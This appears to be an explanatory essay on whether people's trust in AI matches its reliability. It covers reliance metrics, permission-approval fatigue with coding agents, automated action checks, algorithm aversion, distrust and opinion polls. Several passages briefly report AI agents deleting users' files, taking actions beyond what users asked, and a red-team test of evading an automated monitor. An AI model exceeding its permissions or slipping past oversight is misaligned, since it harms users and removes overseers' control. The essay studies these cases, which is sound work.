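Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a system. Calibration is how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the whole system over the long run.

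Suppose Ines's agent succeeds in 99% of renaming jobs, 90% of merging jobs and 60% of jobs that involve reading figures from scanned receipts. If she gives it equal numbers of each, it succeeds 83% of the time. If Ines expects 83% on every type of job, she is right on average, but her trust has no functional specificity. She should stop checking only when she expects a success rate above 97.5%, so she will keep checking everything, including the renaming jobs, which are reliable enough to leave unchecked.

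Now suppose she does distinguish between the jobs, but expects success rates of 85%, 83% and 81%. She is still right on average, but her trust has poor resolution, because her expectations differ by only four points while actual performance differs by 39. Her trust has temporal specificity if it changes when performance does, falling on the day the scanner starts leaving streaks on the receipts and rising again when someone cleans the glass.

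People who are trusting by nature are not necessarily worse at matching their trust to a system. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation noticed 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers. In another study, people who were more inclined to trust others were also better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust their trust more readily to what a system can do, but present this as a question for further research.

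### Counting right and wrong reliance

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so many of them count what people do with advice. In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees an AI system's answer and then gives a final answer. The informative cases are those in which only one of the two was right to begin with. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard names for what can happen:

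- If the person was right and the advice is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance.
- If the person was wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance.

Two rates summarise the results. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they should, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they should.

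In an invented example, two loan officers each decide whether to approve 100 applications. Each would be right 60 times without help, and the AI system that advises them is right 80 times. One officer always follows its advice, while the other weighs it against her own judgement.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right in the end, always following | Right in the end, weighing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
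| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 80 | 82 |

The officers are almost equally accurate, but only the second can tell good advice from bad. Her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 80%, while the first officer's are 100% and 0%. If the system got worse and was right only half the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the officers' own, the first officer's accuracy would fall to 50%. The second would still be right 70% of the time if she kept the same two rates.

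An older method counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person's first answer was. By that count, the second officer over-relies in 12 of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong. In ten of those 12, she had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which barely distinguishes the two officers. Many also asked people how much they trusted the system or how confident they felt, but Raees and Papangelis warn that the answers do not show whether people rely on it appropriately, since someone may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Twenty of the experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system. Few followed the same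 people long enough to see their reliance develop.

Numerical estimates need a different measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes "weight of advice", which is the fraction of the distance to the AI's answer that a person moves. If Ines thinks a job will take 10 hours, the agent estimates 20 and she settles on 15, the weight is one half. This measure doesn't show whether she was right to move. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts a move to a less wrong answer as good reliance, even if the advice was wrong. By that standard, Ines relied well if the job takes 17 hours, because 15 is closer to 17 than 10 is.

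These counts don't work for questions without a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deals with personal and moral advice, where a person can only ask whether an adviser's decision and reasons fit their own values. It also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

### Feeling able to predict and being able to

Schuff and colleagues tested how well 200 people could predict the output of a simple program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program adds up a score for each word, so its mistakes follow a pattern. For example, it rated both "Average food at best" and "Wasn't good" as positive.

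Each participant saw 20 short reviews with the program's verdicts, half of which were wrong. They then tried to predict its verdicts, including its mistakes, on new reviews such as "I expected it to be better." Afterwards they filled in the six-statement questionnaire on how predictable the program felt and another on how much they trusted it.

On average, people rated the program's predictability at 5.4 out of 7, but these ratings had almost no correlation with how well they had predicted it (r = 0.05). In a statistical model that also accounted for trust, explanations, randomness and time spent, people who felt better able to predict the program were somewhat better at it, and people who trusted it more made worse predictions. Trust and the feeling of predictability had a correlation of 0.56, so their opposite links with accuracy may have hidden each other in the simple comparison.

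One possible reason trust was associated with worse predictions is that a trusting person expects the program to be right. They would predict the sensible verdict for each review, but this program often gave a different one.

For some participants, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, so the program could classify the same sentence differently at different times. Two sentences appeared twice among the examples to give people a chance to notice this. These participants predicted the program less accurately than people who saw the regular version, but they felt just as able to predict it and trusted it no less.

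This is odd, because in the earlier experiment with coloured shapes, people's ratings did differ between more and less predictable systems. Schuff and colleagues suspect that familiarity made the difference. People understand restaurant reviews and may mistake that for knowing how the program will handle them, whereas they have no intuitions about which class an orange triangle belongs to. If Schuff and colleagues are right, the illusion should be strong for AI agents that do familiar work. Ines knows what a tidy folder looks like, so she may feel that she knows what the agent will do.

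The results support part of the predictability view, since people who felt able to predict the program also tended to trust it. But that feeling was barely related to whether they could predict it. The program was much simpler than a language model, and 20 examples are few, so someone who has used an agent for months may judge it better.

People may also fail to adjust their trust when an AI's performance changes. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that tracks a user's trust alongside the AI's reliability. Participants did not revise their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when the AI got worse. A fixed warning shown at every step where the system detected a problem had almost no visible effect by itself.

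### Approving by habit

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work.

A high approval rate does not by itself show over-trust. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who studied each one should approve more than 97%. Rejecting a plan does not always show caution either, because people turn down safe plans when they would prefer a different design. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan, which explains in ordinary language what the agent is trying to do, than with a single command. We would need to know which requests people reject to tell whether they are vigilant.

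Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Ordinary users reject 3% of all requests. If the testers rejected harmless requests at the same rate, they were nearly six times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 requests. That would mean their decisions had lost most of what Lee and See call resolution, here the ability to distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones.

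Anthropic published these results to argue for replacing most permission requests in its product with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. People are probably more careful with their own projects, and under Jacovi and colleagues' conditions, approving a command with nothing at stake is not trust. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Low stakes also don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than tracking the same people over time.

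Other evidence suggests that the decline is real. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. A third of those who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Almost half said they read requests carefully, though the testers' results were much less favorable. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

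Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. An exhausted user who clicks "yes" is relying on the agent whether or not they believe it is trustworthy. Habit becomes over-trust when the user concludes that the next request is harmless because earlier ones seemed harmless, without having checked any of them closely enough to know.

Approving requests without reading them can be sensible. Suppose a dangerous command would lose Ines 20 hours of work and reading a request takes ten seconds. If she always recognised danger, reading would be worthwhile as long as more than one request in 7,200 was dangerous. If she recognised it only 13.6% of the time, as the testers did, more than one in about 980 would have to be dangerous, and at 5%, more than one in 360. So the less attentively she reads, the less she gains from reading. But if she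 clicks through the requests, she would be wrong to believe that she is supervising the agent.

Agents' requests for approval are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

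People supervise agents better when a request describes its consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Every request stated in plain language what the agent wanted to do. People who had to approve each action blocked 60% of the seven, whereas Anthropic's professionals caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the studies differ in other ways. Yan's participants had less time to grow bored because they faced only 18 requests, and they had more reason to stay alert because more than a third of the requests were suspect.

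People can also over-trust a system before they have formed a habit of relying on it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system that helps researchers review scientific literature. When asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking, 22 chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Similarly, the trust of Muir and Moray's pump operators in a new machine began with faith.

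### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

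The obvious explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that people come to trust the agent, and their trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people trusting the agent more as it became more reliable, but Claude, the company's own model, judged whether each task had succeeded.

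Anthropic thinks that experienced users have also changed how they supervise. People who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can say no, while those who let the agent run have to watch it and step in. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions rise together, and would mean people give up less control than the approval figures suggest.

The reasons for the interruptions make this less reassuring. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption therefore shows that the user was paying attention, but not that they were watching for harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere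 else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more human input anyway.

Self-selection could produce the rise in automatic approval without anyone changing their mind. For example, cautious users might approve automatically in 10% of sessions and confident users in 50%, however long they use the product. If a quarter of new users are confident, the average is 20%. If three quarters of those who reach 750 sessions are confident, it is 40%. For that to happen, confident users would have to be nine times as likely as cautious ones to reach 750 sessions. That large a difference seems unlikely, so selection probably explains only part of the rise. The product's settings may explain some too, because new users started with manual approval and had to discover the alternative.

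How much freedom people give an agent seems to depend heavily on the person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that it varied much more between developers than between the activities they used agents for. If trust had high functional specificity, the activity would probably matter more. But developers do make some distinctions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

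Anthropic's data come mostly from programming, where people can run the result to see whether it works. Ines can't check a merged client record this way, so she would give up more if she went from approving each step to watching the agent work.

### What improves calibration

Researchers have been trying to correct people's trust in machines since at least the 1990s, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) sorts the methods into giving people information, making them think harder and teaching them about AI's limitations, and notes that none is certain to work. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention or condition made people's reliance more appropriate, five found that it made their reliance less appropriate, and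 six found no clear effect.

**Stated uncertainty.** An agent that could accurately forecast its own failures would help Ines only if she acted on its forecasts, and people may not. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. However, in a 2008 study of a device for identifying targets in combat, people who knew how reliable the device was relied on it more than people who didn't. Raees and Papangelis report that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance.

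An explanation could help a user notice when an AI system has made a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Raees and Papangelis report that explanations have often increased over-reliance. Explanations that pointed to similar examples or important features had no effect on appropriate reliance, while deductive explanations improved it.

The format of an explanation can by itself affect people's impressions. Some of Schuff and colleagues' participants saw how much each word had counted, with the same information shown either as coloured highlighting or as a bar chart. People who saw the highlighting felt better able to predict the program than people who saw the bars, but they were no better at predicting it, and they trusted it less. A designer who chose between the formats by asking users how well they understood the program would therefore pick the highlighting,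 without improving users' ability to predict the program.

The most consistent successes come from making people think before they accept an answer. This "cognitive forcing" can, for example, require users to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Giving people a second opinion also helped in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

People weigh the effort of thinking against what they gain from it. According to Raees and Papangelis, they are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake would be embarrassing, such as in an email to their boss, than when judging the mood of a tweet. Low-stakes experiments may therefore exaggerate how careless people are at work. The weakness of forced reflection is that it takes effort. People won't reflect on each of several hundred requests in an afternoon, and Schuff and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted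 the version of a tool with which they performed worse.

Correcting a system's mistakes can mislead people about how accurate it is, according to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). In one experiment, a simulated system drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some participants adjusted the boxes, while others only marked the system's answers as right or wrong. Those who adjusted the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, although its accuracy was the same for both groups. Whether they believed the system was learning from them made no difference.

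In two further experiments, participants adjusted lists of the words that best identified a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, and this did not lower their trust. Participants thought the system for photographs was getting worse and the one for texts was getting better, when neither was changing. Correcting an agent's mistakes might make an over-trusting user's trust more accurate, but it could just as easily make a well-calibrated user's trust less accurate.

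Another approach is to demand less of the user's attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. It also suggests making mistakes easy to undo, so that users don't have to catch every problem in advance. But only 20% of the developers in that study logged or audited what their agents did, so many of them might not notice a problem afterwards either.

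People do not necessarily pay more attention when an AI system asks for approval less often. Yan had one group of participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action. But they blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, while the other group blocked 60%. When they were asked about such an action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. They also felt as much in control as everyone else. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since all 31 people who were asked to allow a call to the airport to confirm the flight said yes. But the group that set rules more often approved every kind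 of action that went beyond the task, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Anthropic offers an automatic check in place of most permission requests. A second AI system examines each action and blocks risky ones. In the study with the testers, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose which mode to use, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on.

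Human review added little to the automatic check, which missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those, or 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. The commands that got past the check therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Apollo Research also attacked the check with invented misbehaviour designed to be hard to detect. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

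A user who adopts the check must also decide how far to trust it. Ines would occasionally see it block an action, but she would not see what it let through. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense because when a mistake would waste thousands of hours instead of 20, it is worth spending ten seconds reading a request, even inattentively, to catch much rarer dangers.

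## When distrust of AI is reasonable and what it costs

It would be a mistake for Ines to guard against over-trusting AI by trusting it less on everything. If she lowered her estimate of her agent's success rate by 20 points on every type of job, she would start checking renaming jobs that don't need it. She would also stop giving the agent receipts, although it reads them correctly 60% of the time, so delegating that work and checking it saves her an average of six minutes per job. As Peters and Visser (2023) explain in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, people who use a system too little may need more trust in it, but people who over-trust it need to recognise specific reasons not to rely on it.

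### Distrusting a system that works

Some of these reasons have nothing to do with errors. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate people's risk of illness, then raises premiums or refuses coverage based on the estimates. Customers have grounds for distrust even if independent agencies have certified the system. The insurer earns more if the system overestimates their risk, they can't see how it works, and perhaps no machine should make such a decision.

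An accuracy figure may not show whether a system's errors favour one side. Suppose an insurer's AI system sets the right premium for 950 of 1,000 customers and is wrong by €200 for each of the other 50. If it overcharges 25 of them and undercharges 25, customers as a group pay the right amount. If it overcharges all 50, customers pay €10,000 too much in total, though the system is still 95% accurate.

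Calibrated trust can work in this case, because a customer who knew which way the errors went could allow for them. It helps less when the system makes no errors, because a perfect score would still raise premiums for people who are going to fall ill. They could predict exactly what the system will do and still not get what they hope for. The same score might be welcome if a doctor used it to schedule check-ups. Paaßen and colleagues therefore direct healthy distrust at a particular use of AI in its social setting, not at the system alone.

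Paaßen and colleagues define distrust as a careful or negative stance that is partly reasoned and partly felt. This is broader than refusing to be vulnerable, which people may be unable to do if, for example, their insurer uses an AI system to score them. The paper borrows Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. The insurer takes a risk by choosing the system, while its customers face a danger because the insurer made that choice for them. They can complain or campaign for new rules, but the system will still score them.

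The account is weakest where it includes feelings, since people also feel uneasy about things that are safe. Paaßen and colleagues partly answer this by requiring healthy distrust to rest on something else the person has reason to trust. For example, a doctor may doubt an AI diagnosis because it conflicts with her own experience. By this standard, someone who only feels uneasy should look more closely before refusing.

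Many people lack the experience or time to examine an AI system closely, and some who have good reason to distrust it must use it anyway because an employer or welfare office requires it. So it matters who has to be vigilant. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a German case about false answers in Google's AI search summaries. Google argued that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, but the court rejected this defence because readers had no warning that the content might be unreliable.

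### What distrust costs

Suppose Ines's agent succeeds in 99% of jobs and she has 250 jobs a year. Checking every job takes her 75 hours a year more than delegating them unchecked, and working without the agent takes nearly 200 hours more. She may never notice the lost time, because nothing goes wrong.

Distrust also affects how people think. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments in which people in a distrustful state of mind did better than trusting people when routine strategies failed. But the psychologist Ruth Mayo writes that this state also makes people more likely to reject information, whether it is true or false.

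Paaßen and colleagues accept that healthy distrust could delay useful systems, but think the delay is worthwhile for many current uses, given past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. Their argument is more convincing for an insurer's risk score than for a tool that people choose for themselves and can check. Delay also harms patients if the system would have caught illnesses that doctors miss.

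### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

The best-known evidence that people distrust machines too readily comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, or chose between a person's forecasts and a statistical model's, and their pay depended on accuracy. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

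In a later paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

People do not always start out averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had not first watched the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other causes of aversion, including subjective tasks, high stakes and the difficulty of understanding an algorithm.

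The older experiments used models that did one job and never changed, and participants learned how far off each forecast had been. Today's chatbots do many jobs, change when their developers update them, and can make mistakes that go unnoticed. In the CRiDiT study, people often failed to lower their trust when an AI system got worse, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion.

Most people who resist AI don't seem to be reacting to a very bad experience of their own. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) surveyed over 5,000 people in five countries. Among users of generative AI who rejected its growing use, only 18% said they had had a very bad experience with it, compared with 8% of those who embraced it. But the question didn't cover ordinary mistakes, which were what put people off in the 2015 experiments.

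Trust in AI still appears to depend on the task. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students mostly chose chatbots for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted people less were more likely to choose AI, so distrust of one source can increase reliance on another. The sample was small, and the students only said what they would do.

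Many people also still want some human control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone and 14% on the human alone, while 81% wanted both. One of the university's computer scientists interprets this as a lack of trust in AI. But respondents weren't told that the AI alone would be more accurate than the two together. Adding a human reader is useful if she catches mistakes the AI misses and doesn't overrule it too often when it is right.

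### Why distrust is hard to reverse

A person who over-trusts an agent keeps using it, so its failures can correct them. A person who stops using it collects no more evidence. Suppose many people try an agent, check every job and give up once they have seen more failures than successes. By Laplace's rule, this is when their estimate of its success rate falls below one half, the point at which Ines should refuse to use it. If its true success rate is p, and p is above one half, the proportion who eventually give up is

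(1 − p)/p.

If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, 43% of users stop using it. They had an unlucky start and won't learn that the agent would have saved them 12 minutes per job. If the agent succeeds only 40% of the time, everyone who keeps using it will eventually see enough failures to stop. Experience therefore corrects too much trust but not too little. People who stop also miss any later improvements to the agent.

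Ines can get around this by testing the agent on a copy of an old folder whose correct result she already knows. This takes some time but doesn't require her to trust the agent.

People who have had good experiences with AI tend to trust it more. In each of the four countries for which Edelman gives figures, people who said generative AI had improved their understanding of complex ideas were at least 36 percentage points more likely to trust AI than people who had noticed no effect. But people who already trust AI may also use it more and judge it more kindly.

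### Repairing trust after a failure

Even someone who keeps using the agent should regain trust slowly. By Laplace's rule, an agent that fails once after 100 clean jobs needs another 101 clean jobs to bring its estimated chance of success back to what it was before the failure. So people who lose trust faster than they gain it are not necessarily irrational.

Experiments on people suggest that good behaviour can repair trust, but not fully if the failure involved deceit. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had participants play a money game with a partner who first exploited them and then behaved well. Trust recovered after a consistent run of good behaviour, and it recovered faster if the partner promised to change. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour.

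This distinction makes sense for AI agents too. If Ines's agent loses a record and reports the loss, each later success is still evidence that she can trust it. If it hides the loss, she can't rely on its later reports of success, so she has less evidence for trusting it again.

Studies of robots have tested whether apologies and explanations restore trust. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner had 319 people follow a robot through a simulated building, where it made a mistake before an emergency. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could persuade people to follow it again, but only if the robot offered it when next asking for their trust, rather than right after the mistake.

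In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials worked worst.

An apology that restores trust is not always good for the user. A chatbot can apologise fluently whether or not its next answer will be better, so the apology is not evidence that it has improved. An explanation is more useful if it identifies the cause of the error and the user can check that the developer has fixed it.

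### Systems that distrust people

Banks, employers and governments use AI to decide whom to trust. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) call a system "distrustful" if its owner designed it mainly to avoid trusting the wrong people, with little regard for what is lost by turning away the right ones. The owner is the one who would be vulnerable if trust were misplaced, so the term does not imply that the system has feelings.

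Coleman's condition applies to a lender as it does to Ines. Suppose a lender earns €1,000 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses €10,000 from one that the borrower doesn't. It should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 10/11, about 91%. It will therefore refuse 1,000 applicants who each have a 90% chance of repaying, although about 900 of them would have repaid. It never learns which 900, so the mistake doesn't appear in its records. For the same reason, Ines can't discover that an agent she abandoned was good.

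Knowles and colleagues want developers to count the harm that distrust does to people who deserved trust, an approach they call "humble trust". If the lender in this example valued the harm to each wrongly refused applicant at €1,000, the required chance of repayment would fall to 83%, and all 1,000 applicants would get their loans. But the lender bears the losses from unpaid loans while applicants bear the harm of being refused, so a lender has little reason to make this change unless the law or its customers require it.

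Fraud screening can be worse because fraud is rare. Suppose a system flags 90% of fraudulent benefit claims and 5% of honest ones. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, only 15% of flagged claims will be fraudulent. An official who believes 20% of claims are fraudulent will think 82% of the flagged ones are. Knowles and colleagues point out that officials who expect widespread cheating will take a long list of suspects as a sign that the system works.

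Relying on automated systems can have severe consequences. In Indiana, an automated system removed thousands of people from welfare, some for a "failure to cooperate" that could be as minor as a missing signature. In the Netherlands, a system that learned to look for signs of childcare benefit fraud led officials to penalise innocent families. Some fell into massive debt, and some lost custody of their children. The British Post Office prosecuted over 700 branch managers because faulty accounting software, which was not AI, showed money missing. Many others paid the supposed shortfall because they knew nobody would believe them over the computer.

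Later evidence suggests that the problem persists. *The Guardian* reported in June 2024 that a British government system had flagged housing benefit claims as high risk over three years, and that about two thirds of those claims were legitimate. Officials had wrongly investigated more than 200,000 people.

According to Knowles and colleagues, people whom an AI system wrongly treats as untrustworthy may come to resent it, lose the motivation to show that they can be trusted, or feel contempt for AI in general. They suggest that fear of such treatment helps to explain why the public distrusts AI. This is plausible for people who have been treated this way, but Knowles and colleagues present it as a new theory and did not test it. In surveys, people more often report worries about jobs and personal data.

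### What the polls measure

Americans are using AI more without trusting it more. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% in 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2025). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%.

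People can sensibly use a source they don't fully trust if they check it or have little to lose, though Quinnipiac's Chetan Jaiswal calls the contrast between use and trust a contradiction. The largest group, 49%, said they could trust AI information only some of the time. This could be the best calibrated answer for a system that is reliable on some topics and not others. The 27% who answered "hardly ever" are closer to distrust.

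People are warier of letting AI act. In December 2025, YouGov found that 18% of people in Britain trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval.

General concern about AI in the United States has barely changed since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023 and up from 38% in 2022.

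Trust differs far more between countries. The table shows Edelman's results from October 2025.

| Percentage who trust | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67 | 87 | 39 | 36 | 32 |
| Scientists or AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI | 72 | 87 | 55 | 60 | 53 |
| CEOs to do so | 54 | 83 | 33 | 32 | 27 |
| Government leaders to do so | 38 | Not asked | 29 | 28 | 24 |

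Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) says distrust is almost entirely concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. Edelman's figure for Germany, only three points above Britain's, casts doubt on this. Some of the gap between countries may also reflect how freely people criticise a technology their government promotes.

### Distrust of companies and governments

In Edelman's table, countries with higher trust in AI also have higher trust in CEOs, so it is hard to tell from such figures whether people distrust AI systems or those who build and regulate them.

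Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten US adults lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Young adults are especially suspicious. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. In a survey of 18-to-34-year-olds covered in TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, at least 65% distrusted each of nine leading figures in the industry.

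These attitudes can change without any change in AI systems. According to Good Morning America, the proportion of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026. The White House changed hands in that period, while chatbots did not get worse for Democrats in particular. Opinions of AI's abilities have improved, however. Gallup found that fewer Americans than in 2023 think AI is worse than people at driving or at giving medical and financial advice.

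But many people evidently trust technology companies in general and still have doubts about AI. Edelman cites its own earlier finding that trust in AI was 26 points lower than trust in the technology sector.

Distrust of institutions can turn people against a product that experts consider safe. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* gives the example of genetically modified food. By 2020 only 27% of Americans believed it was safe, whereas about 88% of scientists in one survey did. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because many of the people who build the most capable AI systems also worry about the systems' safety. Someone who distrusts an AI company because its employees have doubts is relying on expert opinion.

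## Whether bonds with AI depend on predictability

A person can distrust an AI company and still be fond of its chatbot. When OpenAI removed a model called GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users accused the company of cruelty and mourned the model as a friend.

One explanation for bonds like this is that predictable behaviour makes people less guarded. Another is that people become attached to anything that seems warm and human, however consistently it has behaved. If predictability matters, attachment should grow as the AI builds a record of steady behaviour, and a sudden change should damage it even if the new version is just as friendly. If warmth is enough, people should become attached to a friendly chatbot quickly and mind a change only if it makes the chatbot colder.

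Steadiness alone is clearly not enough, or people would grow fond of their spreadsheets, but it might still be necessary.

### A trust game with a chatbot

Economists measure trust with a game for two players, an investor and a trustee. The investor starts with 100 points and sends the trustee any number of them. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends x points and the trustee returns a fraction r of the tripled amount, the investor ends up with

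100 − x + 3rx.

The investor therefore gains by sending points if r is above one third. A trustee who cares only about its own points will return nothing, and in a single round the investor cannot punish it. The amount sent is a fairly direct measure of the investor's willingness to be vulnerable, though it also depends on how much the investor likes to gamble.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people play this game with an AI system for real money. There were 400 participants each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person first talked briefly with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, knowing that it was an AI. For some, the chatbot had a human name and emoji, wrote informally and varied the speed of its replies. For others, it looked and wrote like a machine. The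 researchers separately varied whether its manner was warm and empathetic or just factual. Before the game, they told everyone that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points.

People who talked to the most humanlike version rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than people who talked to the least humanlike one, and sent it more messages. But they entrusted it with practically the same number of points. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the results ruled out a difference of 0.2 or more. Self-reported trust didn't rise overall either.

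In Brazil, humanlike design increased participants' self-reported trust and made them more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust in a chatbot that had a humanlike presentation without the warm manner, and were less inclined to see it as a friend. These differences between countries are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

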